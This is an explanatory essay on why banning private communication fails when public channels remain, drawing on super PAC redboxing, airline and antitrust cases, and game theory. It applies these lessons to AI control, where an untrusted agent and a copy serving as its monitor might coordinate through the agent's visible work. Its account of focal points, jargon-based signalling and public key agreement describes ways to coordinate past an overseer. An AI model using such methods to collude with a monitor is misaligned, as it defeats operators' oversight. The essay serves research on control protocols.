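# Why bans on private communication fail when public channels stay open, and what this means for AI control

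## What is a ban on private communication, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

In US federal elections, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. A candidate's campaign may not telephone a super PAC and tell it which advertisements to run, but some campaigns post the same instructions on a public page of their own website, where super PAC staff know to look. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, describes pages on which "voters need to see" means television advertising, "read" means direct mail and "see on the go" means digital ads. The group calls this practice redboxing and considers it illegal, but complains that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency in charge, virtually never enforces the coordination rules.

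A private channel, such as a telephone call, is a means of communication that the overseer or the public cannot read. A public channel, such as a web page, is one that the parties and the overseer can all read. But the overseer may not understand a public message. For example, an official who reads "see on the go" on a campaign site may not know that the phrase is a request for digital ads.

A channel-based ban forbids communication based on the route it takes, regardless of its content or consequences. Few laws depend only on the route. Antitrust and campaign finance statutes target a harm, and the distinction between private and public speech arises later, from what regulators exempt and what prosecutors can prove. One rule in US securities law deliberately makes that distinction.

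### Where three bodies of law draw the line

Antitrust law tries to keep firms competing, because customers pay more when rivals hold prices up together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US statute, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It doesn't mention secrecy, but it does require some kind of agreement, so legality depends heavily on how the firms came to act together. Harmful coordination is called explicit collusion when the parties reach it by communicating directly, and tacit collusion when they reach it without direct communication, by watching and anticipating one another. The OECD (2012), an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, observed that the law almost everywhere condemns explicit collusion and generally leaves purely tacit collusion alone, with a range of practices in between.

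Public announcements fall in that middle ground. In *Collusion in Plain Sight*, the economist Joseph Harrington describes the choice firms face. A secret meeting is the most effective way to reach an understanding, but the firms will almost certainly be prosecuted if evidence of it comes out. A carefully worded public statement is less likely to produce an understanding but also less likely to lead to a conviction, since the firm can always say it was talking to its investors or customers.

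Scholars disagree on what to call cases between explicit and tacit collusion. Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion*, counts collusion as tacit if the firms spoke in hints or said only part of what they meant. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, point to firms that talk once to set up a scheme and never again. Economists would call that explicit collusion, while lawyers would probably call it a tacit agreement, and there is no consensus on whether the law covers it.

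To guard against corruption, federal law caps what a donor may give to a candidate and bars candidates from taking corporate money. Those limits would mean little if a donor could pay the campaign's bills through a nominally separate group. Since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, and other courts built on the decision, super PACs have been free to spend without limit provided that they act independently. The statute, which the Campaign Legal Center (2026) quotes in a complaint against the FEC, treats spending as a contribution if it happens in cooperation with a candidate or at the candidate's "request or suggestion", whether they communicate publicly or privately. The regulations, however, treat public information differently. According to the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, a guide on the agency's website, an advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets three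 tests, which concern who paid for it, what it is about, and how the payer and the campaign interacted. Any one of five kinds of conduct satisfies the interaction test, including a substantial discussion of the campaign's plans. The FEC's *Coordinated Communications* (2006), a revision of the rules, added a safe harbour for publicly available information. If the payer got its information from a public source, which the guide says can be a candidate's website, only a "request or suggestion" can still satisfy the interaction test. As the rules are written, an instruction that a campaign posts publicly for a super PAC to follow could therefore still count as a request.

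This part of securities law aims to stop some investors from getting important news before others. *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), describes companies that gave favoured analysts or large investors advance warning of their earnings. Those people could make a profit, or avoid a loss, at the expense of everyone who had yet to hear. The SEC also worried that managers were using information to win goodwill, since companies had reportedly shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. Under the rule, a company that deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information promptly. This rule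 is closer to a pure channel-based ban than anything in the other two fields, because a company can comply by telling everybody at once.

### What lasting coordination needs

How much losing a channel hurts the parties depends on what they used it for. People or firms that want to coordinate for any length of time usually need a shared understanding of what each should do, a way to see whether the others are doing it, and a consequence for those who don't. An OECD paper on pricing algorithms lists much the same requirements: a common policy, monitoring, and punishment of deviators.

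Talk seems hardest to replace in creating shared understanding. Green and colleagues distinguish starting a collusive scheme from running it. To start one, firms have to settle how they will raise prices, split the gains, and catch and deter cheats. The folk theorems, a family of results in economics, prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain even the monopoly price without a central body to keep accounts or enforce the deal. These theorems are about running a scheme, and do not explain how firms would come to pick that arrangement out of the many possible ones. Harrington notes, however, that collusion can be as simple as an understanding that everyone will raise prices, or stop chasing each other's customers, and that competition will resume if somebody fails to go along.

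The other two requirements exist because colluding firms are tempted to cheat. Take two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, and suppose (the figures are invented) that each earns 10 a day while both charge a high price and 6 a day while both charge the competitive price. A station that undercuts the other earns 18 a day until the other notices and drops to the competitive price for good. If the rival responds the next day, cheating brings in 8 extra once and costs 4 on every day after that. Let δ be the value that a station puts today on one unit of money due tomorrow. It will keep to the high price as long as

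4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 8,

which works out to a δ of at least two-thirds. Now suppose that the rival takes two days to notice. The cheat pockets the extra 8 twice, the punishment starts a day later, and the δ needed to keep a station honest rises to about 0.82. Poor visibility and slow punishment do the same damage: fewer firms are patient enough to stick to the plan.

Competition agencies look for these conditions in real markets. The International Competition Network's *ICN Recommended Practices for Merger Analysis* (2025), guidance from a worldwide network of such agencies, recommends assessing how easily firms can observe one another's prices and output, how quickly they could retaliate, and whether the threat of retaliation would be credible. A firm with no spare capacity cannot convincingly threaten to flood the market. Large, infrequent orders make cheating more attractive because taking one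 contract from a rival may earn a firm more than it would lose from any later punishment.

When Canada's Competition Bureau investigated petrol retailers, it found them telephoning one another to agree on prices and on the timing of increases, even though petrol stations post their prices on large signs. Green and colleagues discuss almost the same case, in which two sellers see each other's prices perfectly and can change their own immediately, and they accept that monopoly pricing would be unsurprising there even if the sellers never talked. Presumably the calls gave the retailers something that the signs did not. Green and colleagues add that the retailers may well have managed some tacit markup before the calls, so the case is evidence that private talk helps, but it doesn't show that collusion is impossible without it.

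A theoretical result points in the same direction. In *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, Awaya and Krishna (2014) model firms that can see neither their rivals' prices nor their sales. They identify conditions under which explicit collusion can bring profits close to a monopolist's, while tacit collusion always falls short by some margin. This result applies to a market where firms see very little. Private conversation adds less when the parties can observe more for themselves.

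Coordination does not always need all three conditions. The International Competition Network reports that some competition agencies do not require proof that firms could detect and punish cheating, because they think tacit coordination can occur without either. A consequence for cheating is also needed only when somebody has a reason to cheat. A super PAC that wants its candidate to win gains little by ignoring the campaign's advice about where to advertise, so it hardly needs to be watched or threatened. It needs only the advice, which the campaign can give on a single web page.

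### The AI set-up

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks such as writing and changing code with little supervision. The company, as the agent's operator, cannot rule out that the agent works against its aims, perhaps because of an unnoticed flaw in its training. An AI system is called an untrusted model when its operator cannot rule this out, even if the system is in fact harmless. The agent produces far more than the company's staff could read, so the operator adds a monitor, a second AI system that reads the agent's work and reports or blocks what looks harmful.

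The operator may not have a monitor that is both trustworthy and capable enough. An older or simpler model may be easier to trust, but it may also fail to understand what the agent is doing. The most capable monitor available may be a copy of the agent, or a similar model that the same developer trained on much the same material. In that case, any reason to doubt the agent is also a reason to doubt the monitor.

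The operator has one system checking another and cannot vouch for either. It fears that they may favour each other, with the monitor passing work it should have stopped. One precaution is isolation, which means denying the monitor and the agent it watches any direct way to exchange messages. This is a channel-based ban, and in one respect it is stronger than any law, because the operator can remove the channel itself. A law against telephoning a super PAC leaves people able to make the call and relies on their fear of getting caught.

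In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the tools that people use against collusion into five families (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance) and propose counterparts for systems made up of several AI agents. One proposed penalty for detected collusion is to disable an agent's communication channels. Isolation applies the same measure from the start. They acknowledge that the comparison with people is imperfect, because a developer can easily copy or slightly alter an agent, which leaves a penalty without a lasting target, and because it is often hard to tell harmful collusion from the useful cooperation that the operator wanted.

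Applying lessons from cartels and campaigns to AI systems is an argument by analogy. A price-fixing case is evidence about firms and cannot establish how a model will behave. The three requirements help show where the comparison is weak. Cartel members are rivals who would each profit by cheating the rest, so they need to watch and threaten one another. Two copies of one model might have no such conflict, and they might start with a good deal of shared understanding that they never had to communicate. If so, they are more like a campaign and its super PAC, which coordinated almost entirely through a public channel, than like two petrol stations.

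Isolation also cannot close every channel, because the monitor has to read the agent's work. The operator can read that work too, so it is a public channel like the campaign's web page. The operator cannot close it without giving up the monitor's oversight. This raises the question of what closing the private channel achieves if a public one stays open.

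## Why can a public message coordinate people as well as a private one?

Closing the private channel achieves little if the parties only need to settle on the same plan, because a public message can do that as well as a private note. A broadcast works better in one respect, because each listener knows that the others heard it too, while someone who finds a note on their desk has to guess who else got one.

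Game theorists call something common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The first few levels matter in practice. Suppose a baker and a butcher can each work alone for a modest, certain profit, or team up to sell hot dogs and earn more. Teaming up pays only if both do it. The baker hears that hot dogs are selling for a good price, but she will still work alone if she thinks the butcher hasn't heard. Even if she knows he has heard, he may not know that she has. He may then expect her to work alone and do the same himself, and if she realizes this, she will work alone too. An announcement over a loudspeaker in the market square removes all these doubts at once.

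The psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues put people in the baker's position. They ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four conditions. In one, a messenger told only the baker the price. In two others, the messenger also told the butcher, who learned either nothing or only a little about what the baker knew. In the last, everybody heard the price over a loudspeaker. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports that more people took the risk of working together after the loudspeaker announcement than after any of the messenger's visits.

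The political scientist Michael Chwe applies the idea to whole societies. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argues that ceremonies work partly because they are public, whatever their content, and that people who need to coordinate do well to sit in a circle facing inwards, where each can see the others listening. The same argument explains why companies advertise "social" goods, which people want more if others have them, on popular and expensive television shows. Some field evidence comes from a study Chwe describes in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, in which a soap opera had an effect only when villagers heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings, and so knew that their neighbours had heard it.

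A broadcast has this advantage over a one-way note, but not over a private conversation, because two people on the telephone also create common knowledge between themselves. With a large group, though, a broadcast saves many calls. A web page also differs from a loudspeaker, because a campaign that posts instructions there for its super PAC cannot see anyone reading them. It has to rely on the super PAC's settled habit of checking the page.

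### One hint can be enough

People can sometimes coordinate with no message at all. *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), describes puzzles he gave to an informal sample of respondents. In one, they had to name heads or tails and would win a prize if their partner named the same; 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. In another, they had to meet a stranger in New York City without arranging a place. More than half picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, so they may have been thinking of the train. In a third, they had to use a map to find a fellow parachutist, and seven out of eight went to the bridge.

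Schelling calls such an answer a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to expect it. A unique choice works better. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who preferred a crossroads each went to a different one.

If the situation doesn't supply a focal point, somebody can create one by speaking. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two partners each had to pick one of five letters and won money only if they picked the same one. The amounts differed by letter and by player, and neither knew the other's amounts. One partner proposed the letter R, and the organiser then cut off all communication. R was worth $2 to the partner who heard the proposal, while another letter was worth $5. Eight of nine people in that position still chose R, because it was the only letter that both players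 had reason to expect. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that one proposal may be enough, even without a reply.

A neutral outsider can also coordinate people. Schelling asked respondents to imagine that one person had lost $16 and another had found it, and that they would forfeit the money unless they independently wrote down compatible claims. In the scenario, a mediator suggested to each person that the finder get a $5 reward, and said the other had received the same suggestion. All 15 respondents followed it, whether they were playing the loser or the finder. Sometimes, though, a mediator can help two people more by telling them different things.

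### What a private signal adds

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the following payoffs, with Ann's listed first.

| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

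Ann and Ben would be fairly happy if both yielded, but that outcome is not stable. If Ann is sure that Ben will yield, she does better to dare and get 7. If she is sure that he will dare, she does better to yield and get 2 instead of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, chosen independently, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Chicken has three. In one Ann dares and Ben yields, in another they swap roles, and in the third both of them leave it to chance. To find the third, let q be the probability that Ben yields. Ann expects 6q + 2(1 − q) from yielding and 7q from daring. She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

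6q + 2(1 − q) = 7q,

which gives q = 2/3. Ann's own probability of yielding must also be 2/3, since the game looks the same from Ben's side. Each then earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, on average. They crash one time in nine.

Now suppose they toss a coin in public. On heads Ann dares and Ben yields, and on tails the reverse. Neither wants to deviate, because each knows what the other will do. They never crash, but each earns only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, slightly less than before, because they also never get the payoff from both yielding.

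A more complex public lottery doesn't help. Once both players have seen the result, they have to play a Nash equilibrium of the game, so the lottery can only select among the three equilibria. The pair earns a total of 9 in each of the lopsided equilibria and 9.33 in the random one, so no lottery over them can average more than 9.33. Without private signals, then, the most that both players can earn is 4.67 each.

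A mediator who speaks to the drivers separately can do better. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. If Ann hears "dare", she knows that Ben heard "yield", so she obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. If she hears "yield", Ben is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding then gives her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring gives her (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so she obeys again. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Each driver gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

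Aumann introduced this idea in 1974, and game theorists call it a correlated equilibrium. Chance, or a mediator, picks a combination of actions using odds that everyone knows. Each player learns only their own part, and nobody can gain by disobeying as long as the others obey. Secrecy is essential here, since Ann obeys "yield" only because Ben might have heard "dare". If the mediator read out both recommendations and both were "yield", Ann would know she could safely dare.

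The mediator can do slightly better by recommending that both yield half the time, and each lopsided outcome a quarter of the time. A driver who hears "yield" then expects 14/3 from yielding or daring, so any further increase in the chance that both yield would tempt them to dare. Each earns 5.25. By a formula in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review of Aumann's work, this is the best possible correlated equilibrium for the pair. A ban on private signals therefore lowers Ann's and Ben's payoffs by a third of a point each compared with the simpler mediator, and by 0.58 of a point each compared with the best one. The larger loss is an eighth of what each can earn without private signals.

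The mediator can be a device instead of a person. In Aumann's original example, which Forges and Ray retell, a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it drew A, and the other only whether it drew C. These partial views of the same draw are enough to coordinate Ann and Ben in Chicken if Ann dares on A, Ben dares on C, and each yields otherwise.

People don't always follow such advice. Forges and Ray describe a laboratory experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which people playing Chicken followed recommendations about 75% of the time when doing so was in their interest, and 53% of the time when it was not.

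The value of a private signal depends heavily on the game. It is worth nothing to two players whose interests are directly opposed. It also doesn't help firms in a textbook market where each decides how much to produce, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and every extra unit costs a firm the same to make. According to Forges and Ray, Liu proved in 1996 that the only correlated equilibrium in that market is the Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with Awaya and Krishna's finding that private conversation can raise profits, because their firms deal with one another repeatedly and use the conversation to catch cheats. At the other extreme, some games have a single Nash equilibrium and many correlated equilibria that give both players far higher payoffs. A ban on private signals could therefore cause a larger loss than the small one in Chicken.

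The mediator example doesn't carry over directly to bans on private talk. The mediator's advice is private because Ann cannot hear what Ben hears, whereas both of them hear every word of a telephone call between them. If nobody else has a stake in the game, they can achieve no more by telephone than by talking in a crowded room. The mathematician Imre Bárány proved that two players who merely talk can reach only the payoffs that mixtures of Nash equilibria already offer. So, at least in this model, an overseer who forbids the call but permits the public conversation doesn't reduce the payoffs they can reach.

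### Agreeing on a secret in public

Bárány's limit applies to players with unlimited computing power, who could break any code. Real people and machines cannot break every code, so public talk can achieve a good deal more for them.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key by courier or registered post. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed that two parties can set up a secure connection using only a public channel and publicly known techniques, so that someone who overhears the entire exchange does not learn the secret.

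Diffie and Hellman's result assumes that the eavesdropper has limited computing power and that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. They believed the problem was hard but could not prove it, and they acknowledged that a fast enough method of solving it would break their system. The parties also need to know whom they are dealing with, so the public directory in which they look each other up must be safe from tampering. If all this holds, the parties can create a private channel inside a public one, which makes the difference between the two much less sharp. The overseer can still see that they are exchanging something unreadable, and could object to that.

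The mediator helped Ann and Ben by keeping something from each of them, which a shared secret alone doesn't do. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) showed in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that cryptography can do this too. For any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the players can get the same payoffs without a mediator by talking beforehand. The proof assumes that the players have limited computing power, can exchange messages freely before they act, and have a secure method for computing something together without revealing their own inputs. Such methods exist if standard but unproved assumptions about hard problems are true.

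But cryptography cannot force anyone to behave. A player caught cheating during the conversation still chooses a move afterwards. Dodis and colleagues therefore add a punishment, in which the honest player holds the cheat to the lowest payoff the honest player can impose. In Chicken that means daring, which leaves the cheat with 2 at best. They concede that in some games the punishment would also hurt the punisher, so the threat might be empty, but they say that a version of the result for most games of interest holds under a stricter test that rules out empty threats.

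Game theorists have found other substitutes for private advice. Bárány showed that four or more people can replace the mediator by talking privately in smaller groups. Lehrer and Sorin, in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, keep the mediator but have it make only public announcements. Each player first sends the mediator a private input and later uses it to interpret the announcement, so the same announcement can give two players different instructions. The players still need private channels to the mediator, but the mediator doesn't need private channels back to them.

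*Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) shows that players can coordinate through public talk without a mediator or cryptography if they understand each other imperfectly. In one example, a physician and a lawyer play a version of Chicken that pays 4 each if both yield, 5 to the one who dares and 2 to the one who yields if only one does, and nothing if both dare. With ordinary public talk, the best they can both get is 3.5. They can do better if each speaks in professional jargon that the other understands with probability 2/3. Their exchange serves as a coin toss to decide who dares, but a player who couldn't follow it yields. Sometimes both therefore yield, but neither can count on the other yielding enough to exploit it by daring. Each earns about 3.67, the same as if a mediator chose with equal odds among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. Blume proves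 that public talk of this general kind can achieve every correlated equilibrium of Chicken. These results show what is possible for players who have worked out the right strategies and expect each other to follow them, not that people or machines would find such schemes by themselves.

### When public talk fails

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them does not change the payoffs. Cheap talk works well when the speaker has no reason to lie, as in the choice of a meeting place, but it can fail completely when interests conflict. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both would therefore promise to cooperate whether or not they meant it,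 so neither has a reason to believe the other. Tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom would bring them 3 each on average, but the loser would refuse to go along. Making the channel private doesn't solve this problem. The players need a reason outside the conversation to keep their promises, such as the prospect of future dealings between the same firms.

Milder conflicts interfere less with coordination. Schelling changed the heads-or-tails puzzle so that one partner got $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Of the 22 people who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it, as did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. If everyone had held out for the $3, nobody would have won anything. The worse-off partner often accepts the focal point because there is no other way to agree.

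Being unable to hear a reply can even be an advantage. Schelling imagines a parachutist who announces over the radio, "I'm staying here, and my receiver is broken." The other parachutist cannot bargain over where to meet and has to do all the walking. A public announcement can similarly commit the speaker to a position before anyone can bargain.

The more serious drawback of speaking in public is that other people are listening. Forges and Ray describe an experiment by Moreno and Wooders based on matching pennies, a game in which players try to outguess each other. Two of the three players had identical interests. Before playing, each player could send text messages privately to one of the others or publicly to both. The results fitted a correlated equilibrium and ruled out Nash equilibrium play. Presumably the allies coordinated through private messages because public ones would have warned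 their opponent. Forbidding ordinary private channels could hurt the parties most in situations like this.

A public message also reaches listeners who may act against the sender, and an overseer is one of them if it understands the message and can do something about it. A price announcement reaches customers and competition authorities as well as rivals, and an opposing campaign can read a redbox as easily as the super PAC can. Whether this deters the sender depends on how those listeners respond. The FEC can read every redbox on the web, but if the Campaign Legal Center is right about the FEC's enforcement record, campaigns have faced almost no consequences for posting them.

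## Do competing firms collude through public announcements?

Most large listed companies hold a quarterly earnings call, in which executives discuss the results with financial analysts. Anyone can listen, including antitrust officials, yet some executives have used these calls to say what they would like their competitors to do.

Harrington collected nine cases from 2001 to 2016, eight of them American, in which he thinks firms used or tried to use public statements to restrain competition. He has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in litigation over two of the cases, which involve chicken and pork producers. He concentrates on statements that mention rivals, since a company has many ordinary reasons to discuss its own plans. Such a statement can describe how the company will respond to its rivals, what the rivals should do, or what they will do.

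A company that describes how it will respond to its competitors is offering either to lead a price increase or to follow one. A leader raises its price and warns that it will reverse the increase if others don't match it. A follower promises to match any increase another company starts. Neither has to name a price, because the leader chooses it and the follower copies it.

Statements about what rivals should do are usually vaguer. An executive may say that the industry has to cut production, praise competitors for their restraint, or complain that they are pricing too low. Rivals can tell what the speaker wants, but not how much each of them should cut. Harrington therefore expects firms to make small cuts and wait to see whether others do the same.

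A forecast can work as an invitation to collude if rivals believe it and act on it. Harrington knows of no documented case in which a forecast alone did this, but forecasts have followed more direct appeals. In 2009, the chief executive of the pork producer Smithfield said that the industry had to solve its oversupply "collectively". Around that time, executives at its competitors Hormel and Tyson told investors that they expected supply to fall.

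### Invitations from Valassis and U-Haul

Valassis and News America were the only two suppliers of the discount booklets that American newspapers carried as inserts. A price war had cut the price of a full page from $6 per thousand booklets to less than $5. In July 2004, Valassis's chief executive told analysts that the company would go back to $6 and give up its goal of raising its market share to 50%. He said that if News America kept going after Valassis's customers, Valassis would return to its previous strategy. These public remarks covered nearly everything the two companies would have needed to discuss in a secret meeting.

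The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, concluded that Valassis would not have said all this unless it expected its only competitor to be listening. The FTC also noted that securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, so News America may have found the public statement more credible than a private one. Because companies can be penalized for lying on an earnings call, what they say there is not quite cheap talk.

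U-Haul rented out 54% of the trucks that Americans hired for one-way trips, and its nearest rival, Budget, rented out 15%. In February 2008, U-Haul's chief executive told analysts that the company was trying to act as a price leader and would be patient, but would respond if it began to lose market share. The chief executive also said that each combination of origin and destination had its own price, so a competitor could hardly tell whether prices were generally rising or falling. Unlike petrol station owners, who can read each other's signs, Budget needed somebody to tell it what U-Haul was doing. U-Haul had also instructed its managers in internal memos to tell Budget directly, so the company may have been using a private channel as well.

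The FTC had no evidence that News America or Budget accepted the invitation to collude, so it could not show an agreement. It relied instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which lets it pursue invitations that nobody accepts. Both cases ended in consent orders, settlements that restricted what the inviting companies could say in future but imposed no penalty. An unsuccessful invitation can still harm customers if the company that makes it temporarily raises its own prices. A customer sued U-Haul on this basis, citing an analysis that suggested an overcharge of at least 10%, and the case settled in 2013.

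Rivals sometimes recognise a public announcement as an invitation to collude. In 2009 an executive at KPN, a Dutch mobile operator, told a trade journal that the company was happy with its market share and would start raising prices, but would make other plans if it lost too many customers. An internal email at its competitor T-Mobile called this a "dilemma", given T-Mobile's ambition to grow. Harrington observes that an ordinary price rise by a rival would have been a very good opportunity for a company that wanted more customers. It was a dilemma only if T-Mobile understood that KPN was asking it to give up some growth in return for higher prices.

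### A baggage fee in Atlanta

The clearest evidence that a public statement changed a competitor's decision comes from a case the plaintiffs lost. In mid-2008, neither Delta nor AirTran charged for a first checked bag. The two airlines carried 92% of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, and each risked losing customers to the other if it introduced a fee alone.

In July, Delta told analysts that it was studying a fee but had no plans to introduce one. On October 23, an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about such a fee. The chief executive replied that AirTran had the necessary programming in place but would prefer to follow Delta rather than lead, and "would strongly consider it" if Delta went first.

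Delta's staff had estimated a 50% chance that AirTran would match a fee, and at those odds they expected the fee to lose $46 million. After AirTran's call, a Delta executive raised the estimate to 90%, and the forecast became slightly positive. Delta's leadership approved the fee four days after the call. Delta announced a $15 charge starting December 5, and a week later AirTran announced the same charge with the same start date.

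These figures give a rough idea of what the statement was worth. Let M be Delta's expected gain if AirTran matched the fee and N its expected result if AirTran did not, in millions of dollars. Treating "slightly positive" as zero, and supposing that Delta changed nothing else in its forecast,

0.5M + 0.5N = −46 and 0.9M + 0.1N = 0,

which gives M = 11.5 and N = −103.5. Delta stood to gain about $12 million if AirTran followed and to lose more than $100 million if it didn't. With so much more to lose than to gain, Delta needed to be about 90% sure of AirTran, and AirTran's answer to an analyst made it that sure.

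Passengers sued both airlines under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The district court let the case proceed at first, but in 2017 it ruled for the airlines without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2018. The district court accepted that collusion was plausible but could not rule out that each airline had decided independently. Harrington, who has read the same evidence, disagrees with the court. The internal documents leave little doubt that AirTran's statement influenced Delta. But the law requires an agreement, and Delta could profit from knowing AirTran's intentions without promising anything in return.

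### Did talk of "capacity discipline" reduce the number of seats?

Airlines also discussed cutting capacity, a much larger matter than baggage fees. On an earnings call in April 2008, an analyst asked how much capacity Delta would have to cut to become profitable. "I think Delta can't do it alone," an executive replied, and said the industry would be in good shape if it cut capacity by 10% by the autumn. Over the next seven years, executives at several airlines called for "capacity discipline" and congratulated one another on achieving it.

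Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2022), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested whether airlines flew fewer seats after executives talked publicly about "capacity discipline". They gathered 520 transcripts of earnings calls by 11 US airlines between late 2002 and 2016, and marked those in which executives used the phrase. A computer search found 248 others that mentioned capacity alongside demand or economic growth. They read these and added the 105 they all thought expressed the same idea. About 41% of calls by "legacy" airlines, the older carriers such as Delta, United and American, mentioned capacity discipline in some form, compared with 12% for most low-cost airlines.

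An airline holds one earnings call for all its routes, but it faces different competitors on each. Suppose Delta and United both talk about discipline in one quarter and American doesn't. Then all the legacy airlines on a route flown only by Delta and United have talked about it, but not all those on a route Delta shares with American. Aryal and colleagues compared such routes month by month, controlling for how many seats each airline normally offered on the route, how it was changing its flights overall that quarter, and trends at the airports at both ends. A general decision by Delta to shrink would therefore not produce the result by itself.

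When all the legacy airlines on a route had talked about discipline, each airline there offered about 2% fewer seats on average over the next three months (95% confidence interval about 0.8% to 3.2%). For comparison, the average change on routes where the legacy airlines could all have talked but did not was 3.67%. Fares seem to have risen by about 0.6%, though this estimate is less certain. The estimated drop in seats depends somewhat on the method. An early draft, *Public Communication and Collusion in the Airline Industry* (2018), put it at 1.45%, and a later variant that allows an airline to behave differently against each set of competitors gives 1.5%.

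When only one airline on a route talked about discipline, it offered 1.7% more seats. Aryal and colleagues also found no cuts on routes with a single airline, or where all but one of the legacy airlines had talked. These results suggest that airlines weren't just telling investors about cuts they would have made anyway, since those cuts should not have depended on whether rivals talked too. Airlines don't seem to have been learning about demand from one another's calls either, because an airline that had said nothing didn't react when all its legacy rivals talked.

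Some other results are harder to reconcile with collusion among the legacy airlines. On routes that low-cost airlines also flew, the low-cost airlines cut their seats by 3.4%, although they seldom mentioned discipline. An airline outside the understanding would normally add seats when its rivals withdrew. In the variant that allows for each set of competitors, the legacy airlines' own cuts on these routes disappear, while the low-cost airlines' cuts remain. Perhaps demand fell on those routes in a way that the study's controls missed. Aryal and colleagues also checked whether talk in one month was related to seats in the month before, and found a 0.7% effect in the opposite direction. There should have been no detectable link if the talk were unrelated to other influences on seats, though they considered the result reassuring.

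The study therefore adds to the evidence of coordination from the statements, but doesn't prove it. The Department of Justice investigated the airlines in 2015 and closed the case in January 2017 without bringing charges. American settled a lawsuit by passengers for $45 million and Southwest settled for $15 million, while Delta and United had not settled when Harrington wrote in 2022.

### When secret cartels became riskier

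If public statements can replace private ones, firms should make more of them when private talk becomes riskier. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020) tested this in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* using the spread of leniency laws, which let a cartel member escape or reduce its punishment by reporting the others. The United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, and dozens of countries adopted similar laws over the next two decades.

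It would be hard to learn much by comparing convicted firms with the rest, because the most successful cartels never get caught. Bourveau and colleagues used foreign laws instead. American firms had little influence over when Canada or Japan would adopt one, but many cartels are international, and a confession in Tokyo can expose the American side of a conspiracy. They calculated each US industry's exposure to these laws as

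E(j, t) = Σₖ w(k, j) × L(k, t).

Here w(k, j) is the share of industry j's sales that came from country k as imports in 1990, and L(k, t) is 1 if country k had a leniency law by year t and 0 otherwise. If imports from Canada made up 5% of an industry's sales in 1990 and imports from Japan made up 10%, the industry's exposure would rise from 0 to 0.05 when Canada adopted its law, and to 0.15 when Japan did. Using the 1990 shares throughout prevents later changes in trade from affecting the measure.

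Bourveau and colleagues then followed American listed companies from 1994 to 2012. They compared changes in disclosure between more and less exposed industries, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. They first confirmed that the foreign laws had made collusion harder. As an industry's exposure rose, authorities convicted more international cartels in it, and the American companies' prices, profit margins and share returns fell.

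Companies then became more open about their products and customers. A listed company has to file its important sales contracts with the SEC but can ask to black out sensitive details such as prices. Companies made fewer of these requests as their exposure to the laws rose. After Canada adopted its law in 1999, for example, three American drug companies stopped blacking out details in their sales contracts. In a larger sample of 1,605 companies, words such as "product", "customer" and "service" also made up more of executives' opening remarks on earnings calls. In the industry most exposed to each law, the law's adoption explained on average 19% of the variation over time in a company's requests to black out contract details, and 5% of the variation in its use of such words.

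This is the most direct evidence that making a private channel riskier moves information into a public one. The effect was stronger in industries where a cartel had recently been detected and where collusion is easier, such as concentrated industries and those whose companies sell similar products. After the laws, profitability fell only a little at companies that talked more about their products, but fell a good deal at those that did not. Bourveau and colleagues found no effect when they dated the law of each industry's main foreign supplier four years early, or when they used the law of the country that supplied the industry least.

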